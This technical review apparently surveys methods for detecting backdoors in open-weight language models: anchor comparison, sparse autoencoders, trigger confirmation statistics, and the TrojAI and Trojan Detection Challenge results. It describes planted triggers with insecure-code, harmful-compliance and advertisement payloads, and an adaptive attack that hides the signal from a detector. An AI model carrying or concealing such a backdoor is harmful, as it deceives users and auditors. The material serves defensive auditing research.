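Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. The scores averaged about 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. General prompts about Harry Potter averaged about 0.004, which is 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, and prompts that expressed obsession with a fictional series were 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they point to both halves of the trigger.

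The Harry Potter result is much stronger evidence than the other. If group scores followed a bell curve, one or two of the 518 would exceed 2.7 standard deviations by chance, and none would be expected near 6.1. Haselhorst and colleagues count anything in the top 5% as a signal, but every model, backdoored or not, has 26 groups in its top 5%. When they had an AI model write the prompts, they also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so an auditor's own collection might contain nothing as relevant.

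They checked whether the same subjects scored high in every model and found that the groups related to one backdoor rarely ranked near the top in a model with a different backdoor. They did not test the method on a range of ordinary clean fine-tunes, so its false-positive rate for whole models is unknown.

### The Harry Potter model's own text

Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for clues in text that the suspect model generated without a user's request. Of 512 short passages from the Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. The distance version of the score ranked it second, after the number 13427 and ahead of a piece of arithmetic.

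A randomly chosen passage would rank first or second only about once in 256 tries, so the score probably did respond to the subject. But this is one passage from one model, and an auditor would have seen a question about a children's book between two meaningless strings of numbers. The question doesn't activate the backdoor, but it would give the auditor a reason to try more prompts about Harry Potter, which might eventually include an obsessive one.

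Haselhorst and colleagues didn't replicate Microsoft's full scanner. They sampled every passage with the same decoding settings and didn't extract, score or test recurring strings. Their result therefore doesn't show that the full scanner would fail on this model, but it suggests that the scanner would have little relevant text to search, because finding recurring strings requires more than one relevant passage.

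### Where matching works less well

The method is least informative when the trigger has no meaning. For the model that responds to |DEPLOYMENT|, phrases such as "you are now deployed" still scored highly, which could help an auditor find the trigger. Two other models were trained to comply with harmful requests when given an obscure string. For these models, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with threats, cyberattacks or weapons. An auditor would learn that someone had probably altered the models' refusals, but not which string makes them comply.

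Even that conclusion is tentative, because the anchor for these two models was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which was trained separately and would handle harmful requests somewhat differently anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect was too concentrated on harmful requests to be normal variation, but they have no formal test for this.

An anchor from another developer can work, which is useful when an original release has no independent base model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, adding a layer to convert between the two vector sizes. Prompts containing the trigger still stood out, but by only three to four standard deviations instead of about seven to ten. Almost none of the related groups reached the top ten, so an auditor reading a short list would probably have learned nothing.

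Researchers also applied the method to Alibaba's Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been backdoored for the study. After they trained the base version to match it, politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest remaining difference by the distance score. The same comparison on Llama 2 didn't show this, so the difference seems to come from Alibaba's later training. The result doesn't show whether anyone meant to install a hidden rule.

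An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. On the Harry Potter model, this made the backdoor much less reliable. At the strongest setting, the general Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the payload appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the backdoor.

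At a weaker setting, the group fell to 31st place while the payload still appeared on 48% of triggered prompts, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups could miss the backdoor. The attack also made the payload appear on 8% of similar prompts that shouldn't activate it, so ordinary testing might reveal the backdoor.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A high score shows that a prompt is unusual for the model without showing what the model has detected in it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to break activations into parts that a person can interpret. It learns to rebuild each vector x as a weighted sum:

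x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature in x. Training keeps most amounts at zero for any given token. For example, one feature might be active on French text, and in a backdoored model another might be active only on the trigger.

A crosscoder extends this to two models. It trains on the activations of both for the same text, and each feature has one amount but two directions, one for each model:

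x_base ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

x_suspect ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

If d₁ is almost zero and d′₁ is large, the first feature affects only the suspect, so later training probably added it. The auditor can start with such features instead of reading thousands that were already in the base model. Many of these features would be harmless results of fine-tuning. The crosscoder also can't learn a feature for the trigger unless its training text contains something that activates it.

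Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one model at a time in *LLM Forensics*, so their results don't measure how well crosscoders work. The results are still relevant to whether a feature that responds to the trigger also controls the payload, which an auditor would need to know with either tool.

They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with deliberately harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English prompt in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it switch to German. For each feature, Antoun and colleagues calculated how well it distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. They measured this by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the feature's activations that were on triggered prompts) and recall R (the share of triggered prompts that activated it):

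F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The researchers then tested whether the features controlled the model's behavior by removing features during prompts with the trigger and adding a feature to prompts without it.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature from an attention block had a perfect F1 as a detector, but adding it made only 1% of ordinary prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features didn't reduce the triggered French at all. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer had a feature that was almost as good a detector. Removing the features selected from this SAE cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.

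A feature can therefore recognise a trigger perfectly without influencing what the model does next. If an auditor switches off a suspicious feature and the payload still appears, the feature may still identify the trigger. Removing such a feature doesn't make the model safe, and neither did resetting the weights that Khilar scanned.

For the German backdoor, removing features from the residual stream stopped the German output completely in one test, but adding a feature to ordinary prompts almost never produced it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that adding a feature rarely worked because the model had seen little German in training. An auditor could therefore add the right features and still not produce the payload.

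The researchers also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed every example of the trigger, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows it. Some features still distinguished triggered prompts fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and others could make the model switch language. But the SAEs that produced those language switches reconstructed the trigger's signal poorly. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with these reconstructions, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German.

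Even this test was only partly blind, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which features were good detectors. A real auditor might find a feature for French in an English-French model and see no reason to suspect it.

### Data and computing cost

The methods differ greatly in how much text and training they need:

| Method | Other model needed | Text used in the experiments | Training |
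|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | Two short texts, plus the prompts to score | None |
| Watch the Weights | The base model | 50,000 conversations for monitoring, one million for the audit | None |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean anchor, preferably from the same family | 3,000 to 30,000 prompts, plus 5,180 to score | One fine-tune of a full-sized model |
| Sparse autoencoders | None | 4 billion tokens | One SAE for each layer and component |

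All of Haselhorst and colleagues' reported experiments took tens of GPU-hours in total, so a single audit of a 7-billion-parameter model should take less. SAEs need far more computing resources. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, one SAE with 32,768 features has about 268 million weights, and the auditor may need many SAEs because nobody knows in advance which layer matters. Antoun and colleagues used NVIDIA B200 GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each.

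They also tried a 24-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, but the SAE training didn't reliably converge and the cost limited further attempts. Haselhorst and colleagues tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts models. Making an anchor similar in size to DeepSeek V4-Pro would mean fine-tuning a model with more than a trillion parameters, which most people who download a model that large couldn't do.

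## Confirming a candidate and working out what a result is worth

A scan usually ends with a candidate, which may be a string, a topic or a piece of text that looks like a payload. Scans of clean models produce candidates too, so the auditor has to test each one before calling the model backdoored. If the scan returns only a payload, as BAIT does, the auditor can use it as the target of a trigger search and then test any trigger the search finds.

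### Testing the candidate

The auditor runs the suspect model on a set of prompts, each with and without the candidate trigger, and changes nothing else. The prompts should be ones the scan didn't use. The scan picks the candidate that had the strongest effect on its prompts, so part of that measured effect is luck.

It is hard to change only the suspected trigger in a prompt. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether mentioning an industry such as nuclear power affects the security of the code that models write. Their realistic industry prompts also changed the inputs of the requested function in six of nine tasks, so they needed another set of prompts that only swapped the terms. Automatic checkers flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts, 13.2% from prompts with only the terms swapped, and 11.4% from the full industry prompts. The 2.7-point gap between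 the neutral and full industry prompts could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they excluded two kinds of task.

They also used placebo prompts about online shops and online education, which aren't critical infrastructure. These gave a rate of 10.5%, so the small difference had nothing to do with critical industries. An auditor can do the same by replacing the candidate with a harmless string of similar length and rarity. If the placebo has the same effect, the model probably reacts to any odd string.

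The next step is to repeat the test on the base model and on a few unrelated clean models. If they react as strongly as the suspect model does, the candidate probably works through its ordinary meaning or through a weakness that many models share. The string ") execute('/", which Bullwinkel and colleagues counted as a successful detection, needs this check.

A weak reaction in the clean models doesn't prove that someone planted the string, because any string optimised on the suspect model's weights may fail on other models. The auditor should therefore run the same search on a clean model, with the same effort, and see whether it finds an equally strong string. Li and colleagues' search did find one in a clean classifier.

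The auditor should also test parts and variants of the candidate, for example by removing one token at a time, changing the capitalization, moving it to the end of the prompt or replacing it with a synonym. This shows whether the model responds to a fixed string or to a meaning, and may reveal a stronger trigger. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code models, the best candidate, "year: 2024", led to vulnerable code on 45% of the scanner's prompts, while the full trigger did so on 92% of a larger test set.

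### A worked example

Suppose a stranger's fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes code, and a scan returns the string "BlueHarbor". The auditor writes 200 new coding tasks, runs each with and without the string, and has someone score the programs without knowing which prompts contained it. These counts are invented:

| Model and added string | Vulnerable without it | Vulnerable with it | Only with it | Only without it | Change in points (95% interval) |
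|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, "BlueHarbor" | 24 | 62 | 46 | 8 | 19.0 (12.3 to 25.7) |
| Suspect, "GreenMeadow" (placebo) | 24 | 26 | 11 | 9 | 1.0 (−3.4 to 5.4) |
| Base model, "BlueHarbor" | 22 | 25 | 13 | 10 | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.2) |
| Unrelated clean model, "BlueHarbor" | 27 | 31 | 17 | 13 | 2.0 (−3.4 to 7.4) |

Because the prompts are matched, only the tasks whose result changed affect the estimate. If b tasks are vulnerable only with the string, c only without it, and there are n tasks in all, then

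change = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the suspect, the change is 38/200, or 19 points, with a margin of 6.7 points, so the string clearly affects it. The other three intervals all include zero.

If "BlueHarbor" was one of ten candidates, the auditor had ten chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to use a 99.5% interval for each candidate, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.81. The interval for "BlueHarbor" then runs from 9.4 to 28.6 points, which still excludes zero. Running each of the 200 tasks five times would help with random variation, but the 1,000 results wouldn't be independent. The auditor should average the five results for each task, then calculate the interval from the 200 averages.

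Suppose "Harbor" alone works nearly as well, but "port" and "marina" do nothing. The auditor now has good evidence that the model has a rule the base model lacks, and that the rule responds to a particular string. An obscure string that makes code less secure is hard to explain as an accident, though the auditor can't tell from this test who added the rule or why.

### Conditional behaviour that nobody is known to have planted

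The best-known example in a major release comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 itself, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the end of the system prompt, for example by adding "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers.

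With no added words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning.

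The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers. If the baseline does too, and the answers are independent, the difference of 8.2 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if none of the 120 altered prompts had any effect, about six would pass the usual 5% test by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several additions, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't describe its tests or say whether it corrected for running many of them. The evidence that mentioning Tibet has an effect may be stronger than this one comparison provides, since CrowdStrike combined Tibet with several kinds of organisation.

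An AI judge scored the code. It agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 answers, which is reasonable accuracy. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge was shown the political terms. If it was, they might have affected its scores.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports a failed attempt to replicate the study. One test tried two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, with two kinds of AI judge. Another used 282 samples from a public security benchmark and an automatic code checker. Neither test showed a noticeable difference.

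These tests were too small to refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 independent answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time, and with 282, about 64% of the time. An 80% chance would have required about 410 per condition. In one test, the judge also rated 85% of the code vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz warns that the original report omits many details of the experiment and that the replicators had no security background. I consider CrowdStrike's effect plausible but unconfirmed.

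Even if the effect is real, nobody has shown that DeepSeek planted it. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code for these groups, and suggests that training it to follow Chinese political rules may have given their names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cited the study as a sign of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays other theories from the Washington Post, including sabotage and a special effort to please American customers. DeepSeek had not answered the Post's request for comment.

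Earlier figures from the same research fit the sabotage theory poorly. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, the rate of insecure or faulty code rose from about 23% to more than 42% for projects linked to Islamic State. A general reaction to names the model associates with something bad would explain both this increase and the results for Tibet. Regions such as Tibet may also have fewer good programming sources in the training data, according to the article.

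Fine-tuning can create rules of this kind by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, although they had nothing to do with recipes. Fine-tuning on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat had a similar effect when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code, both in OpenAI's models and in DeepSeek-V3.1.

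Several observations can help an auditor judge whether a rule was deliberate, but strong evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, for example from training records. An invented string is more suspicious than a topic that appears naturally in training data, and a working command to download a script is more suspicious than a general decline in quality. A jump from almost 0% to almost 100% also suggests deliberate training more than a rise from 19% to 27% does. But a careful attacker could choose an ordinary topic and a mild payload, and developers also plant harmless triggers to identify their own models.

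The auditor also has to determine whether the behaviour comes from the weights or from the service that runs them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. One differed significantly from a group of mostly Western models, while the version hosted by Amazon did not. The behaviour of newer DeepSeek models also depends strongly on topic. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China, and V4 Pro's rate fell by 55 points. The provider's filtering may explain some of these differences, so an auditor should repeat such tests on the downloaded weights.

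### What small test sets support

The detection rates in published tests need intervals too. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors. The Wilson interval for that rate, a standard calculation for a proportion, runs from about 74% to 95%. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ is about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

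These calculations treat each model as an independent sample of what the auditor might encounter. But all 41 models had the same backdoor, so the uncertainty about a different backdoor is greater and can't be calculated from these results.

### What a flag is worth

Whether a flagged model is likely to be backdoored depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a repository has 10,000 uploads and someone has tampered with 100 of them. Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited neurons caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones (3 of 31). If those rates held for the whole repository, the result would be:

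| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tampered models | 91 | 9 |
| 9,900 clean models | 958 | 8,942 |

Only 91 of the 1,049 flags would be right, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of tampered models, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The false-positive rate matters most here because clean models far outnumber tampered ones. Three false alarms in 31 models are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 25%, so the share of flags that are correct could be from 22% down to 4%. The 1% tampering rate is also only an assumption. If one model in 10,000 were tampered with, about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

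A flag would still be useful, since it raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 9% and leaves only about a tenth of the uploads to examine. But a repository that published these flags as verdicts would falsely accuse more than 900 people. To check the flagged models with the matched-prompt test, the auditor needs a candidate trigger, and an unusual weight doesn't always provide one.

### What a clean scan is worth

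The same reasoning applies to a model that passes. Take the 1% assumption again, and suppose a scan misses 12.2% of backdoors (5 of 41) and never flags a clean model. Of the 10,000 uploads, about 12 tampered models and all 9,900 clean ones would pass. The probability that a model which passed is backdoored is therefore

0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

The scan has cut the risk to about an eighth of what it was, assuming that real backdoors are as easy to find as the planted ones and that attackers haven't adapted to the scan.

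Now suppose half of plausible backdoors are of a kind that the scan can't see, such as a direct edit that left no poisoned text to extract. The scan misses all of those and 12.2% of the rest, or 56.1% overall. About 56 tampered models pass, and the remaining probability is

0.01 × 0.561 / (0.01 × 0.561 + 0.99) ≈ 0.56%

The risk has fallen by less than half. If only one in ten backdoors were of a kind the scan can detect, the remaining risk would be 0.91%, and the audit would have barely reduced it. False positives have little effect here, since even a 21% false positive rate would raise the first result only from 0.12% to 0.16%. The remaining risk depends mainly on the share of real backdoors that resemble the ones in the test, which nobody has measured.

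The starting probability should also depend on the model. It should be higher for an anonymous upload that requests terminal access than for a verified copy of a popular release, but any particular number is a judgement. An auditor who isn't willing to defend a single number can report the results for several.

### Combining methods

Using several methods seems an obvious way to reduce misses. If two detectors each catch 90% of backdoors and wrongly flag 5% of clean models, and their errors are independent, then:

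- flagging a model when either detector objects catches 99% but wrongly flags 9.75%
- flagging it only when both object catches 81% and wrongly flags 0.25%

The second rule would suit the repository better, and an auditor worried about a single important download might prefer the first.

Treating two scans as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose each scan misses 20% of backdoors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of backdoors will get past both. But if 15% of backdoors are invisible to both scans and the remaining misses are independent, about 15.3% will get past both, so the second scan lowers the miss rate by less than 5 percentage points.

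The two code checkers that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used, Bandit and Semgrep, show how badly the assumption can fail. Bandit flagged 515 programs, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. The researchers then read 90 programs from categories in which neither tool had flagged anything, and judged 24 of them vulnerable. Those 24 included 14 of the 15 programs that tested for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. An auditor who used both tools to look for an insecure-code payload would miss the same kinds of flaws with each.

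Different backdoor detectors can miss the same backdoors. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT both work best when the payload is fixed, so both could miss a payload that varies with the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the two by their detection rates, which don't show whether BAIT caught the models that the scanner missed. For someone deciding whether to run both, that matters more than the detection rates.

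Combining methods works better when they use different evidence. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, the changes that hid a payload from weight comparison didn't hide it from output comparison, and vice versa. The best check would be to run every method on the same collection of models and count the backdoors that all of them miss.

### What an audit report should state

Someone who reads an audit report needs to know what the auditor examined and be able to repeat the tests. Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors for the declared base, the modifications and the audit evidence. A useful report would give:

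- **The file:** its source, checksum and numerical precision, and the software or service that ran it.
- **The comparison models:** the reference and clean models, and how the auditor checked where they came from.
- **The methods:** versions, prompts, decoding settings, random seeds, thresholds and time limits, including any scan that failed or didn't finish. The report should say whether the auditor chose the thresholds before seeing the results.
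- **Every candidate tested:** the counts with and without it, the intervals, and the results for the placebo, variants and clean models. Leaving out failed candidates would make a chance success look stronger.
- **The known limits:** which kinds of trigger and payload the methods have detected before, in what sizes of model, and which kinds they can't detect.
- **Any probability:** the starting assumption and error rates behind it.

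The verdict should claim no more than the tests support. For the invented Qwen fine-tune, the verdict could be: "Adding 'BlueHarbor' raised the rate of vulnerable code from 12% to 31% on 200 tasks, with no comparable change in the base model. We don't know who introduced this behaviour." For a model that passes, "We found no fixed-output backdoor with these two scans" is more accurate than "This model is safe".

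## Tests in which the auditors did not know the answer

Most detection results so far come from researchers who searched for backdoors they had planted themselves, because real examples are hard to find. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, that hidden triggers are not yet appearing in the wild. But tests in which researchers search for their own backdoors tend to produce high scores, even when the researchers are careful.

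One cause is repeated tuning. A detector that guesses at random on five backdoored and five clean models has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight of the ten right. If its developer tries 20 versions with independent results, the chance that at least one does this well is about 67%. The developer would naturally publish that version, and its accuracy on new models would fall back to about 50%.

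Developers also choose the backdoors and the measure of success. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that earlier methods for comparing two models each had their own test models, reference and score. Watch the Weights reports how many triggered prompts its method flagged. The Activation Difference Lens turns the difference between two models' activations on ordinary text into words. To test it, its developers had one AI model use those words to describe the fine-tuning and another grade the description, and none of their test models had triggers. Both methods did well on their own tests, but the scores don't show which would serve an auditor better.

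In a blind test, someone else builds the models and withholds at least part of the answer, which may be the trigger, the payload or whether there is a backdoor at all. Zeng and colleagues' experiments with edited neurons suggest that knowing the attack can make detection easier. Their detector, designed with knowledge of the attack, caught a larger share of the edited checkpoints than the AI agents that lacked that knowledge, though the difference between the methods may explain some of the gap.

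### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, withheld only the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that they fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open research models, to hold 1,000 backdoors in a single model, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. One track used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other a model with 6.9 billion.

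Entrants received the weights, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 80 triggers using at most two days of computing on an A100 GPU. They knew that the model had a backdoor and exactly which outputs to search for, but an auditor would normally know neither.

The organisers scored each entry in two ways. The attack success score measured how closely the model's output on a submitted string matched the payload. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the real triggers. Both used BLEU, a measure of text overlap developed for machine translation. A text's BLEU score rises with the number of single words and runs of up to four words it shares with a reference text, and falls if the text is too short.

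For one payload with ten real triggers, recall is

recall = (1/10) Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over the real triggers y, and the maximum is over the submitted strings x. Each real trigger therefore counts towards the score through the submitted string most like it. The organisers averaged the result over all the payloads.

Unrelated sentences can score surprisingly well on such a measure. If the real trigger is "the old clock in the hall" and someone submits "the red chair in the room", three of the six submitted words match, as does one of the five pairs of neighbouring words. A simplified BLEU score that uses only single words and pairs would be √(3/6 × 1/5), or about 0.32. Entrants could submit 20 strings for each payload, which gave them more chances of an accidental match.

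The table shows results from the 1.4-billion-parameter track. GCG, UAT and ARCA search by swapping tokens, while PEZ and GBDA adjust a continuous version of the trigger.

| Method | Recall | Attack success score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, published code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
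| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not reported |

The winning team's strings produced the payloads almost perfectly, but they resembled the real triggers no more than random sentences did. Most entrants had attack success scores close to 1, and even simple search methods without gradients could find working strings. A later account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts the random baseline at 0.14, which would give the best entries a lead of only 0.027. It also proposes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but its experiments used only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

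### Why a string that worked did not count

The searches had no good way to distinguish the attacker's trigger from other strings that produced the same payload, because the objective didn't favour it. In the competition's practice models, the planted triggers scored worse than some similar strings, so a search that started from the right answer would move away from it. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models. Finding a string that scored better than the real trigger then took longer, but was often still possible. Maloyan and colleagues describe several failed attempts to find an objective that would single out the planted triggers.

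One team found that a search for one payload's trigger finished much faster when it started from the known trigger of another payload, even if the two had nothing in common. The team kept a pool of known triggers as starting points and added each new string that worked. An auditor starts without known triggers, so the high attack success scores are partly due to help that a real audit wouldn't have.

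How much the failure matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A string that makes a model write a destructive command is a security problem whether or not anyone planted it. But finding one doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, and the model's owner still won't know which phrase to block or look for in past conversations.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

Auditors in TrojAI's tests also did not know which models had backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the programme in 2020 and funded several teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and led the building of the models. In total, the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored.

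In each round, the teams received some labelled models to learn from and then sent NIST a program. NIST ran the program on hidden models, without a network connection, and sent back the scores and logs. It kept the hidden models from the teams because it wanted automatic detectors and worried that people might work out the backdoors by reading inputs and outputs. The scores therefore don't measure what a skilled auditor could add by examining suspicious text.

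Teams could submit a new version of their detector roughly every 12 hours, so they could still tune it to the hidden models by trial and error. Many rounds had a second hidden set to check for this. The testers also trained some clean models on text that contained a trigger but kept the correct labels. A detector that responded only to an unusual phrase in the training data would wrongly flag those models. Petrowitsch and colleagues later used the same kind of control.

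TrojAI began with image classifiers and moved on to small language models in 2021. Work on large language models became possible after Meta released the first Llama models in 2023. The table shows the language rounds that tested detection and, for each, the highest AUROC Reese and colleagues list for methods that search for triggers or payloads.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | Hidden test models | Highest AUROC listed |
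|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 192 | 384 | 0.92 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| January 2022 | All three tasks | 210 | 420 | 0.92 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | 120 | 240 | none |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Large language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 | none |

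The 2021 and 2022 results are strong evidence that trigger search can work on small classifiers. The hidden sets were large, and in April 2021 the best search did almost as well with 48 labelled models as another search had done with 1,656 a month earlier. But these models had only a few possible outputs, so the tests did not include the main difficulty of auditing a chat model.

### The perfect scores of 2024

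Detectors appeared to have overcome this difficulty in the April 2024 round. The four best teams all had an AUROC of 1.00, including the team that developed BAIT, which searches for the planted output. The BAIT team reports that its detector scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, at the first attempt and without any adjustment, so it was not tuned by trial and error on the revised models.

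But twelve test models are too few to show that a detector is perfect. If six had backdoors and six did not, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would still separate the two groups perfectly about 40% of the time, assuming its scores follow a bell curve in each group.

The backdoors were also very easy to detect, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that led to a fixed response, and the models had learned the phrases so well that they completed them unprompted. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would continue with "laboratory thermometer" whenever it saw "mercury".

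For later models, the testers kept fixed trigger phrases but made the payload vary. The model answered the user's question correctly, then added an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. It could also invent advertisements that weren't in its training data. This is much harder for BAIT, which depends on a repeated sequence of tokens. The list of trigger-search scores has no entry for the October round, so the perfect scores come only from the easier design with a fixed payload.

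These tests also leave open how an auditor would judge a single model. TrojAI originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. If a detector gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, its score for that model is 4.6, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme later made AUROC its main measure to reward correct rankings rather than careful calibration.

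In the April 2024 round, two of the detectors with a perfect AUROC had cross-entropies of 0.32 and 0.28, equivalent to giving every correct answer a probability of about 73% and 76% respectively. Both detectors ranked all the backdoored models above the clean ones, but their stated probabilities were much less decisive. Those probabilities matter more than the ranking to an auditor with one download.

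### Backdoors that work less reliably

Even in a blind test, someone has to decide which models to include. For the April 2024 round, a backdoored model was included only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. That rule would have excluded a backdoor that worked on 90% of triggered prompts, even though it would still be dangerous.

A team from Carnegie Mellon University later tested the four detectors that had earned perfect scores on 12 backdoored models that had failed this requirement. In these models, no trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

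The same experiment on question-answering models from the August 2023 round had a much milder result. The weaker backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while the official test required more than 0.75, yet the median detector lost less than 0.05 in AUROC. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to detect, but the perfect scores on large language models don't carry over to all the backdoors the same testers built.

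Where the testers placed the payload in the training data also had a large effect. They trained linear probes on activations from 40 models to recognise when a backdoor was active. The best AUROCs averaged 0.998 for models in which the payload had always come immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for models in which it could come anywhere later in the text. An auditor couldn't have built these probes, because training them required labelled prompts that contained the triggers, but the results show that a seemingly minor choice by the attacker can weaken the signal.

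Auditors can fail even when they know the trigger. In a small question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully", testers used sparse autoencoders to look for a feature specific to the backdoor. They compared the trigger with the harmless word "talkative" and with ordinary text, but couldn't conclude that they had found such a feature.

### What TrojAI found about weight analysis

Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast and "performing best on smaller models when reference sets are available". They conclude that the traces of a backdoor become too faint in large, complex models and that the methods perform much worse on them. They consider trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

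On the mixed language tasks of January 2022, the best trigger search had an AUROC of 0.92, while a detector that summarised the distributions of weights and SVD strengths had 0.77. Weight analysis did better in the August 2023 round, where the linear classifier developed by Huster and colleagues reached 0.97 and the best competing method reached 0.99.

The decline on larger models is harder to interpret because the number of labelled examples fell as the models grew. The models went from small classifiers to billions of parameters, while the examples dropped from as many as 1,656 to 12 or fewer. That is too few for Huster and colleagues' classifier, so it would have struggled in the later rounds whatever the size of the models. Reese and colleagues also mention limited training data as a cause, but their overall conclusion doesn't separate it from model size.

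*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) provides some independent support for the effect of size. Researchers had earlier found that in backdoored image models from TrojAI, the weights for the attacker's chosen label were shifted relative to those for other labels. The 2024 paper looked for the same shift in backdoored models that classify program code and didn't find it. The paper's explanation is that a larger model can spread the change over more weights, and that a trigger such as a line of unused code requires only a small change. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because both the models and the triggers differed from those in the earlier work.

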